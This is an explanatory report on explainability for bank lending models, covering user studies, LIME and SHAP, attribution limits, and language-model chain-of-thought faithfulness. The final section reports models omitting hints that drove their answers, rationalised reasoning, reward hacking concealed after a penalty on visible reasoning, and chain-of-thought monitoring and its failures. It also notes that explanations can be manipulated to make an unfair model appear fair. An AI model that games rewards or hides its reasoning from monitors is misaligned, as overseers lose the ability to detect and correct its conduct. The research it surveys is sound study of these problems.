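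An earlier report from the same group, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), found that naming concepts slowed readers down. Each additional concept added about 8 seconds to the response time in one setting and 5 in the other. Writing out the conditions in full instead of naming them saved about 15 and 12 seconds. The researchers had expected names to save time, because readers wouldn't have to go through the same long condition repeatedly. The result matters for linear models with heavily engineered inputs, since each engineered input is a new concept the reader has to learn.

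Complexity made people slower and less satisfied in these experiments, but had little effect on how often they were right. People seem to have compensated by taking more time. A test that measured only accuracy would have missed these effects. The extra time can be considerable at work. If a loan officer needs ten more seconds to read the display for each application, 200 applications take her over half an hour longer.

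The format of a rule can matter even when its content stays the same. Lage and colleagues cite a 2011 credit-scoring experiment by Huysmans and colleagues in which people preferred decision tables to the other formats and answered more accurately with them. A decision table lists combinations of conditions with the decision for each, like the sixteen-row table that could replace the small loan rule. But Lage and colleagues also cite a 1992 study by Subramanian and colleagues in which people preferred trees to tables for games. Slack and colleagues mention another 2011 study, in which Allahyari and Lavesson found that people considered trees more understandable than rules.

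After training a small tree, a bank can rewrite it as a table or a set of rules without changing any decisions, and then use whichever format its loan officers read best. The bank therefore doesn't have to settle on a format when it chooses a learning method.

### A new comparison of trees and weights

Whether people do better with a tree or with weights also depends on the data. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, March 2026) found this in an experiment with 340 people. The researchers trained small neural networks to judge the quality of wines and whether mushrooms are edible, using six inputs for each. They approximated each network with a decision tree two or three levels deep and with a logistic regression that had three or six weights. Participants saw the tree, the weights or a mixture of the two, and tried to predict the network's output. In some trials the explanation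 was hidden, so they had to rely on memory.

For mushrooms, people predicted 79% of outputs correctly with the tree in view and 66% with the weights in view. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that the tree did better because the relationships in the mushroom data were less linear than those in the wine data, and because the mushroom tree had two fewer leaves. For wine, people working from memory predicted 72% correctly with the weights and 64% with the tree. Overall, people did significantly worse when the tree was hidden, but hiding the weights made no significant difference. People can more easily remember that alcohol counts in a wine's favour than a series of thresholds in the right order.

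Participants also had to change one input so that the network would give a different output. A refused applicant faces roughly the same task if the bank gives her its model and leaves her to work out what to change. Participants did badly at this. For wine, they succeeded in 44% of attempts with the weights and 27% with the tree. For mushrooms, success rates did not differ significantly between the formats.

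The poor result for trees is partly due to the approximation. Each tree or set of weights agreed with the network on only 90% of the cases shown, and its thresholds didn't exactly match the network's. Someone could therefore read the tree correctly, move an input just past its threshold, and still fail to change the network's output. This wouldn't happen if the tree were the bank's actual model, but the task would still require people to reason backwards from the output, which most of them find hard. A computer can quickly find the smallest change to the inputs that would change a tree's output, so it makes more sense for the bank to calculate it than to expect the applicant to find it in a diagram.

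Another 300 people failed a short comprehension test at the start and didn't take part, so the percentages describe only people who had shown they could read the display. Loan applicants in general would probably do worse.

### Whether people make better decisions

Loan officers usually have to decide whether to follow a model's output, not predict it, because they can see it on the screen. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) studied this decision in four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression.

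The model used either two inputs (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Participants either saw its weights or got only its predictions. Everyone saw all eight inputs for each apartment. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which the two versions gave the same rounded prediction. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. As expected, those who saw the weights of the two-input model predicted its output best. Those who saw all eight weights did worst, even compared with those who saw no weights.

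Being able to predict the model's output didn't lead people to make better estimates. On ordinary apartments, people with the clear two-input model followed it no more closely than people with the eight-input black box. Following it more closely would have helped them, since the model was more accurate than they were. People who had any version of the model did better than people who had none, but being able to see inside it made little difference.

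Participants who could see the model's weights did less to correct its inflated price for an unusual apartment than those who couldn't. The researchers had invented the apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised the predicted price by $700,000. Participants who had a model, with or without visible weights, overestimated the price compared with those who had none. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower prices closer to those in the rest of the country, gave the same results.

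Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations. People who are busy with a display full of numbers may not notice that the apartment is odd. Or their price estimates may have been influenced by their predictions of the model's output, which they had to make first. People who understood the model predicted correctly that it would output a very high price, and may then have stayed close to that number, in which case understanding the model better led them to a worse decision.

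In the third experiment, 999 people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and could then revise their estimates. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model with a quantity called the weight of advice:

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. The average weight of advice was about the same for the clear two-input model as for the eight-input black box. Presenting the black box's predictions as a human expert's also made no significant difference. This time, people who saw the model's weights were no worse at correcting its mistakes.

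The fourth experiment tested the explanation that people overlook oddities. This time the 800 participants didn't predict the model's output, so their own predictions couldn't influence them. Those who saw the weights were again worse at correcting the large errors. But when a message in red pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, people corrected the errors more, and those who saw the weights did essentially as well as those who didn't.

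A bank could adopt both remedies whatever learning method it uses. It could have loan officers record their own view before they see the score, and it could flag unusual applications automatically.

The experiments were limited to one linear model and to members of the public who earned a few dollars and had nothing to lose from a bad estimate. A professional who prices apartments every day would probably notice a third bathroom. The results still contradict the common assumption that people who can see how a model works will catch its mistakes.

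Readable weights can still help people find a model's mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew which apartments to invent because they had read the weights and seen that the model would overvalue bathrooms. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. Their work resembled that of a validator, who has time to search the whole model for weaknesses. The weights distracted their participants, who worked more like loan officers, handling one case after another.

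### How much depends on the learning method

Of the three outcomes, ratings are the most closely tied to the kind of model when no explanations are added. People like small trees and dislike networks without explanations. Once the bank adds explanations, their design can affect ratings as much as the kind of model does. People can also feel that they understand a tree better while knowing less about it, so a high rating is weak evidence that a loan officer understands the model.

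A model's learning method gives some indication of how well people can predict its outputs. When people worked through the steps themselves, they did clearly better with small trees than with small networks. Neither trees nor linear models were better in general, because the result changed with the data, the task and whether people could still see the model. Predicting outputs, or forward simulation, is still a popular measure, and *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses it to study the effects of partly wrong post-hoc explanations.

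There is much less evidence on how the kind of model affects people's decisions. The apartment experiments varied the number of inputs and the display but always used linear regression, so they don't show whether a bank's loan officers would make better decisions with a tree than with a forest.

Most of the models that people could inspect were also small. The trees had at most three levels in the wine and mushroom experiment and five or six in the heart and brain-scan studies, while the linear models for apartments had at most eight inputs. Nobody had to read a tree with hundreds of leaves. The comparisons also left out generalized additive models, which are very accurate on tabular data. The experiments therefore do not directly show whether a validator should choose a generalized additive model with twelve curves or a tree with forty leaves.

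## Tests of explanations computed after training

Some post-hoc techniques only need to run a model, so they work the same way on a scorecard, a random forest or a neural network. If their explanations are good enough, a bank can choose the most accurate learning method and add explanations afterwards. It then matters much less that trees are easier to read than networks. LIME and SHAP, two widely used techniques of this kind, both produce feature attributions.

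### How LIME fits a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. The idea is that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may be roughly linear close to a single case. To explain why a bank's model refused an applicant, the program:

1. makes thousands of variants of her application by randomly changing some of the inputs;
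2. runs the bank's model on every variant;
3. gives each variant the weight exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is its distance from the real application and σ sets how slowly the weight falls with distance;
4. selects a few inputs with lasso and fits a linear model to the outputs, so that errors on the closest variants count most.

The explanation consists of the weights of a small linear model. In 2016, computing an explanation took under 3 seconds on a laptop for a forest of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes for a large image network.

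An explanation computed after training can reveal a serious fault in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out messages correctly. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. In the training data, 99% of the messages containing "Posting" were about atheism.

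The explanation also depends on σ. Suppose a model approves everyone who earns at least $40,000, and the applicant earns $30,000. If only variants within $5,000 of her income count, the model refuses all of them and income gets a weight of zero in the explanation. If variants $20,000 away also count, income gets a positive weight. Ribeiro and colleagues admit that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the variants and showing the result to the user.

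### How SHAP shares out an output

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the inputs. Write *v*(*S*) for the model's output when it "knows" only the inputs in the set *S*. With *n* inputs in a set *F*, the Shapley value of input *i* is

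φᵢ = Σ over all *S* ⊆ *F* without *i* of [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ].

The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before input *i*. The second is the change in the output when *i* is added to *S*. The formula therefore averages the change that *i* makes over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time.

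Suppose a credit model with two inputs gives these scores:

| | No stable job | Stable job |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 20 | 30 |
| High income | 50 | 90 |

An applicant with a high income and a stable job scores 90, and an applicant with neither scores 20. If we reveal the first applicant's income first, it adds 30 points and the job then adds 40. If we reveal the job first, it adds 10 and the income then adds 60. Averaged over the two orders, income contributes (30 + 60)/2 = 45 points and the job (40 + 10)/2 = 25. These add up to the 70-point difference between the two applicants.

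Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values have three properties at once. The contributions add up to the model's output, a missing input contributes nothing, and an input's contribution doesn't fall when the model changes so that the input matters at least as much in every combination. There can still be more than one right answer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof takes *v* as given, so somebody has to decide what it means for an input to be missing. If we compare the applicant with the average of the four kinds in the table, the starting score is 47.5, income contributes 26.25 and the job contributes 16.25.

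This choice matters more when inputs are correlated. Suppose a model scores people only by income, with 80 for high and 40 for low, and that half of all applicants have a high income and exactly those people have stable jobs. One version of SHAP replaces a missing input with values drawn independently of the others. For a high-income applicant, it attributes all 20 points above the average to income. Another version draws the missing values based on the known inputs. Since a stable job implies a high income, it attributes 10 points to income and 10 to the job. The second result reflects what can be inferred about the score from the job, but an applicant could easily take it to mean that the model used her job.

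SHAP values also depend on which output they explain. The small loan rule gives 4, 3, 2 and 1 points and approves at 6, and this example assumes that all sixteen kinds of applicant are equally common. The refused applicant has a clean record and a home but neither a high income nor a stable job. The SHAP values for her score are +2 for her record, +0.5 for her home, −1.5 for her income and −1 for her job. For the decision itself, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0, they are about +0.18, +0.02, −0.32 and −0.32. Income now counts no more than the job, because either would have been enough to get her the loan. The values for the decision are the same whether the bank stores the rule as points or as a tree, although the tree never checked whether she owned a home.

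### Which models allow exact attributions

With 30 inputs, the Shapley formula runs over about a billion sets, so an exact calculation needs a shortcut, which some model classes have. For a linear model with independent inputs, each input's contribution is its weight times the difference you get from its value minus its average. The Shapley values for the applicant's score above come from this linear formula.

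In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) proved that computing exact Shapley values also takes only polynomial time for single decision trees and for ensembles that add or average the trees' numerical outputs. The Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values, so a program can explain each tree separately and add the results. This shortcut fails if the trees vote on a yes-or-no decision. Marzouk and colleagues proved that computing exact values is then NP-hard, and they proved similar results for neural networks. The problem is hard for both voting trees and neural networks even in the simplest version of SHAP, which fills in missing inputs from one fixed reference case.

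*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) shows that when inputs are independent, computing SHAP values is as hard as computing the model's average output. For a yes-or-no model and equally common cases, that average is the share of cases the model classifies as yes. Computing SHAP values is then about as hard as counting completions, which is easy for trees and #P-complete for networks.

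The results showing that exact attributions are easy to compute for trees assume that a missing input takes values independently of the known ones. If the program must account for correlations between inputs in the data on past applicants, computing exact values is NP-hard even for a single tree or a linear regression. A bank with a neural network will normally use an approximation such as Kernel SHAP, which samples some of the sets of inputs. Marzouk and colleagues note that such approximations have no formal guarantees. The learning method therefore still affects explainability, because it determines whether the bank gets the exact attribution or an estimate.

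### Disagreement, instability and manipulation

Techniques meant to show which inputs mattered often give different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such techniques at work, and 21 had often encountered such differences. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and towards approving it in another.

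Krishna and colleagues then compared six techniques on tables, text and images. The six were LIME, Kernel SHAP and four techniques based on gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes. On a neural network trained to reproduce COMPAS risk categories from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of techniques ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German credit data with twenty inputs. For news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words in the same positions. But LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on images when both scored whole regions instead of pixels.

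Some of this disagreement arises because the techniques measure different things. In the linear model 2*a* + *b*, for example, the gradient is 2 for *a* and 1 for *b*, so *a* ranks first. If *a* = 1 and *b* = 5, multiplying each gradient by its input gives 2 and 5, so *b* ranks first. Both rankings are correct, since *a* has more effect per unit and *b* adds more to this output. Krishna and colleagues found the corresponding split among the gradient techniques, which agreed closely within each type and disagreed strongly between types. A data scientist who knows which quantity she needs can settle such a case.

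The validator may not know, however. Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to 25 people from universities and companies. When these people chose one, they often cited the technique's theory or publication date, or a better match with their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky for a validator, because she is looking for models that behave in unexpected ways. Krishna and colleagues report that, of only 14 people who had met such disagreements in their own work, 12 (86%) either used an arbitrary rule of thumb or had no way of resolving them.

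The learning method seems to affect how much explanations disagree. Disagreement was at least as strong for the neural networks as for logistic regression on both tables, and Krishna and colleagues suggest that it may grow with a model's complexity. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanations part of the training objective. A bank could use this to get more consistent explanations, but they could still be wrong.

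LIME can also give different weights when it is run twice on the same application, because it draws its variants at random. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the technique fairly robust to this, while *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook. Drawing more samples reduces the random error but doesn't help the bank choose how wide a neighbourhood to use.

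Deliberate manipulation is a more serious problem for a supervisor. Krishna and colleagues cite research which found that LIME and SHAP can be manipulated to make an unfair model appear fair. A lender that controls both the model and the explanations could do this, and a supervisor who sees only the explanations may not notice. She would need to be able to run the model herself.

### When an attribution can't answer the applicant's question

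Suppose that SHAP gives an applicant's income a contribution of +10. A higher income would not necessarily raise her score further, as the following three models show. Each model uses only income, which has three equally common levels, and the applicant is in the middle one.

| Model | Low income | Middle income | High income | Average | SHAP value for her income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60 | 70 | 50 | +10 |
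| B | 40 | 60 | 50 | 50 | +10 |
| C | 20 | 50 | 80 | 50 | 0 |

Her income has the same attribution under models A and B, but a higher income would raise her score under A and lower it under B. Under C, her income has an attribution of zero although it completely determines the score. The SHAP values are correct in all three cases, but they measure how far her income moved the score from the average, not how the score would change if her income changed.

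Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their result covers every attribution technique that is both *complete* and *linear*. A technique is complete if the contributions add up to the difference between the output and its average over some baseline cases. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the contribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline case to the case being explained.

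Suppose someone uses such an attribution to guess whether the model's output rises or falls with the input near this case. Let *p* be the rate of correct guesses she can guarantee for every rising model, and *q* the rate for every falling one. By the theorem, *p* + *q* ≤ 1. Tossing a coin already gives *p* = *q* = 0.5, so using the attribution can't guarantee a higher sum. The proof constructs a rising model and a falling one with the same attribution, much like A and B.

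The theorem requires a model class rich enough to contain both. Neural networks usually meet this condition, but linear models do not, and their attributions do reveal the direction. A bank can know this difference before training. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds that scores for single inputs can fail even on very simple functions when the inputs are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of inputs instead.

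A worst-case theorem might not matter if training rarely produced the models it describes. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They tested whether attributions showed which way to change an input and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tabular data were simple enough for local methods to work.

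### What people learn from post-hoc explanations

Even an imperfect explanation might help people understand a model. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) tested this in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, with 1,150 online participants and six attribution techniques for images, excluding LIME and SHAP. Participants studied images with the model's predictions, and some participants also saw highlighted areas as explanations. All participants then predicted the model's output for new images without seeing explanations.

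The explanations helped in two of the three tasks. In one, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. After the last round of training, participants without explanations correctly predicted 63% of its outputs, compared with 84% for those who had seen the areas highlighted by the best technique. Explanations also helped people predict the outputs of a network that classified leaves, but not those of a network that often confused two kinds of fox. Colin and colleagues suggest that highlighting shows which parts of an image a network uses but not what it detects there. Knowing that a network used the ears does little to help people predict its output if both kinds of fox have similar ears.

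They also scored the techniques with a common automatic test of faithfulness, which removes the pixels a technique rates highest and measures how far the model's output drops. These scores didn't predict which techniques helped people. A bank therefore can't assume that the technique with the best automatic score will be the most useful to its staff.

Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, tested LIME and SHAP on a neural network that sorted Boston housing data into three price classes. Of the 46 participants, all with experience in machine learning or data science, 24 saw LIME explanations and 22 saw SHAP explanations. The five inputs were renamed so that participants couldn't rely on common sense. The two groups understood the explanations about equally well overall, but SHAP users scored significantly lower on a case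 near the boundary between two classes than on a clearer one. This matters for applications such as lending, where borderline cases are often the ones a loan officer has to think about.

Participants then predicted the network's output for two cases that it had misclassified. They were right in 20 of 48 attempts with LIME and 15 of 44 with SHAP; guessing among the three classes would be right about a third of the time. After they saw explained examples of misclassified cases and counterfactuals, these numbers rose to 31 and 23. The improvement may partly come from practice, since the questions and test cases were the same both times. The study also had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much LIME and SHAP helped.

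Neither study controlled how correct the explanations were. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, published in March 2026 by Baer and three colleagues, controlled this by simulating both the AI and its explanations. The simulated AI classified wavy curves by whether one particular stretch contained a peak or a valley, and the curves had many other peaks and valleys. Each explanation highlighted a stretch of the curve, and the researchers varied how much of the highlighting covered the stretch the AI used. The 200 participants each practised on 20 highlighted curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's output for 20 more, where guessing would give 50%.

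| Correctness of the explanation | Participants | Average share of outputs predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% |

People did significantly worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, so the study doesn't show whether small errors matter. Going from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, probably because people at 70% were already close to guessing.

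Even among the 51 participants who received fully correct explanations, only 23 predicted at least 80% of the AI's outputs, and only 12 of those 23 could describe its rule. When the explanations were 55% correct, 37% of participants still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, so an applicant or loan officer who gets a poor explanation may not realize it. However, these percentages apply to highlighting on curves and don't show how accurate SHAP values must be for a loan application.

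People can also read too much into correct explanations. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 participants four types of explanation for a logistic regression or a decision tree. Participants understood feature importance better than counterfactuals, but they were also more likely to infer things it didn't contain and to be overconfident in those inferences. A bank that uses attributions should probably say what they leave out, for instance that a large contribution doesn't tell the applicant what to change.

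### What a bank can find out by running the model

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For example, a validator may want to know whether changing an input by up to 5% of its range can move the output by more than 1%. If such a change exists and the output can't change faster than the input, each random try has at least a 40% chance of revealing the effect. Five tries find it with a probability of at least 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. For ten inputs that may only matter in combination, the chance per try drops to 0.4¹⁰, about one in 10,000, and the validator needs roughly 20,000 tries. That is still feasible for most models, but the number of tries grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

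This approach suits the applicant's question about what would have got her the loan well, because the bank can check any proposed change on the model itself. Rudin's argument against explanations that imitate a whole model doesn't apply here. The learning method hardly matters for this requirement, as long as the model runs quickly and the bank keeps the version that made the decision.

A loan officer who wants to know whether a refusal makes sense needs more than an attribution. An attribution can reveal an absurd reason, as LIME did with the word "Posting", but a plausible reason doesn't confirm that the model is sound.

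The validator can also test specific suspicions by running the model. She can change one input in each of 10,000 past applications and count how many decisions change. But suppose the model makes a strange decision only when twenty yes/no facts take one particular combination. Ten thousand random applications would have only about a 1% chance of including that combination. If the model were a small decision tree, she could read it and find the strange leaf. Ruling out unexpected behaviour therefore requires a readable model or a mathematical proof, and both depend on the model class.

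Some questions are beyond any such technique. In *What do algorithms explain?*, Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024) imagine an email user who asks why her spam filter blocked a message and what distinguishes spam from normal mail. They argue that current explanation algorithms can only answer questions that can be answered by representing the model as a simple function of inputs people understand. Explaining the filter doesn't establish what spam is. Similarly, an applicant who asks whether the bank was right to consider her a risk needs evidence about borrowers as well as about the model.

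A supervisor may also require the bank to state which steps led to a decision. However many times she ran the model, she could not tell, for example, whether the bank stores the small loan rule as points or as a tree, because both give the same result for every applicant, so she would have to look inside the model.

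## Language models: how training changes what their explanations reveal

If a supervisor asks which steps led to a decision, a language model can produce an answer in plain English. For example, a bank could give a model an applicant's statements and covering letter, and it would return a decision with a page of reasons. US supervisors leave generative AI out of their current guidance on bank models, but the case is worth studying because the reasons look like the explanation people have been asking for. An applicant might find them easier to read than a decision tree, but they may not describe how the network reached its decision.

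*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility (whether people find it coherent and understandable) and its utility (whether it helps them do what they want to do). Language models write plausible text about almost anything, so plausibility is weak evidence of faithfulness.

### Where the written reasons come from

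A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. To write an answer, a program repeatedly runs the network on the text so far and adds a token. A *chain of thought* is reasoning that the model writes in this way before its answer. Developers train *reasoning models* to write long chains of thought, mostly by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well.

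The chain of thought can be part of the calculation. Most language models are transformers, and an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can perform in sequence before it outputs a token. A longer calculation has to pass its intermediate results through the text. But a network can also compute an answer internally and then write reasons that had no effect on that answer. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) calls these two cases computation and rationalisation.

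Readers can't tell from a language model's written reasoning whether the model used it to reach its answer. Researchers therefore cut the reasoning short or insert mistakes, and check whether the answer changes. If it does, the model was using the text, though it may also have used other calculations that it didn't write down.

One example of rationalisation involves simple addition. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports how other researchers traced the way Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Part of the network estimated the sum of "something near 36" and something near 60, while other parts worked on the exact calculation. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the 1.

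### Planting a hint and looking for it in the reasoning

Tracing a network's internals is slow, so most measurements use a faster test. The researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should include it.

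Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used this test in 2025 on two reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to twelve open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the faithfulness rate is the share of these in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

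Young measured it in two ways. A strict language-model judge decided whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A looser method first searched for keywords and passed only the unclear cases to three other language models. The table shows seven of the twelve models.

| Model | Parameters | Strict judge | Looser method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 685 billion | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 117 billion | 84.9% | 94.7% |
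| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 32 billion | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 32 billion | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | undisclosed | 39.7% | 37.1% |

These are all neural networks, yet their strict rates range from about 40% to 90%. Size explains little of this. OLMo-3.1 and QwQ both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates are 25 percentage points apart. Young concludes that training and model family matter more than size. This is plausible, but the models come from different companies and differ in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

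The choice of judge also matters a lot. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the twelve under the strict judge and first under the looser method. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), classifies the same cases in three ways and reports overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1's 74.8% is almost twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the model may have changed since. It would be a mistake to quote any of these percentages as a model's faithfulness without saying how the researchers measured it.

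When the hint was the professor's opinion, the looser method found an acknowledgement in 97.3% of the answers that the hint had changed, while the strict judge found one in only 53.9%. Presumably the reasoning often mentioned the professor without presenting his opinion as a reason for the answer. A bank could have the same problem if its model mentioned a branch manager's negative note and then attributed the refusal entirely to the applicant's debts.

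Which text people see also matters. Using a rough keyword count, Young found that the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases, while the final answer mentioned it in about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. If the bank stores the reasoning but sends the applicant only the final answer, its validator may be able to find an influence that the applicant never hears about.

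Hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary questions instead, asking "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. This kind of unfaithfulness occurred at rates of up to 13% in production models, but only 0.37% in DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. Both of these models usually failed to mention the hints in Chen and colleagues' test, so a model that rarely contradicts itself in this way can still leave out what influenced its answer.

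### Does written reasoning count as an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that it doesn't, at least without further checks. They looked at 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought and estimated that 244 of them treat the technique as a form of interpretability. Among the medical papers it was 16 out of 42. They require three things of a faithful chain of thought:

- The steps must be sound, for example logically or legally correct.
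- The answer must depend on them. If the model would give the same answer with a step negated, that step is irrelevant.
- They must disclose all the causes that matter.

Existing models have failed on each count. Barez and colleagues describe a model that wrote in its reasoning that the longest side of a triangle was 16, then used the right value, 13, without mentioning a correction. Somebody who followed the written steps would get a different answer, so the model must have worked out the 13 in some other way. In another case they describe, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, and the model invented arithmetic that led to 4.

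Soundness doesn't really belong in a definition of faithfulness. If a model refuses an applicant a loan because it added up her debts incorrectly, an accurate report of the wrong sum is faithful to the computation. The report is also very useful to her, because she can point out the error.

A different problem with the negation test is that it can miss reasons that overlap. Under the small loan rule, an applicant who answers "no" to all four questions scores 0 and is refused, because he needs 6. Negating any one answer raises his score to at most 4, so each answer fails the test, even though the four together are the whole reason for the refusal. Testing overlapping reasons requires negating several at once.

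These are objections to the definition, and the examples are still evidence against trusting the text. The better reply to Barez and colleagues is that reasoning can be informative without being a complete explanation. If a task is too hard for the network to do without writing out its reasoning, it has to do some of the work in the text, and a reader can learn something from that. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that monitors reading the reasoning caught misbehaviour on coding tasks very reliably. Barez and colleagues partly agree. They don't require the reasoning to match the internal computation one-to-one, and they accept that an incomplete chain can provide enough insight for a particular task.

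However, a necessary chain of thought can still leave out what the reader is looking for. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports monitoring failures in cases where the model demonstrably needed its reasoning to reach the answer. For example, a model that has to total a year of bank statements may need to write down the monthly sums, but the applicant's address could affect its decision without being written down. The validator could check the sums from the text but would have to test the effect of the address separately.

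### What happened when Google penalized the reasoning

The best evidence that training affects faithfulness comes from a Google training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Models trained by reinforcement learning sometimes reward hack, meaning they earn the reward without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

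Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose that the number of hacks rose by the same 26%. For every 100 hacks at the start, there would be 126 at the end:

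| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks the reasoning mentions | 88.8 | 80.1 |
| Hacks the reasoning leaves out | 11.2 | 45.9 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

Someone who counted hacks by reading the reasoning would conclude that hacking had fallen by 10%, when it had risen by a quarter. The drop in vocabulary would suggest an even larger improvement.

Training in general might have made the reasoning less open, regardless of what the penalty applied to. But in a comparable run after Google fixed the mistake, when the reward no longer depended on the visible reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. Google analysed these two small runs afterwards, and the exact percentages may not carry over to other models. The direction is what one would expect, because a penalty on words gives the model an incentive to drop them, which it can do either by giving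 up the shortcut or by using it without mentioning it.

A description of the network wouldn't have revealed this, because the difference was in which text the penalty applied to. Google cites this result as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. A bank that fine-tuned its own model could easily make the same mistake. If it penalized every explanation that mentioned an applicant's postcode, those mentions would probably disappear, and the validator would lose the easiest way to notice that the model still used the postcode.

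### Models that write less, or control what they write

A developer can weaken the link between reasoning and answer without penalizing anything. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studies two indirect measures of how much the reasoning reveals. One is how well a model performs without writing any reasoning, since a model that can do more work internally needs to write less of it down. The other is how well a model can follow instructions about what its reasoning should look like, since a model that can do this could also keep things out of its reasoning.

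Ordinary progress seems to worsen the first measure. The usual score for a model's basic training is perplexity, which is low when the model predicts text well. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity are better at reasoning without writing out their steps. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation and wants every leading developer to publish these figures.

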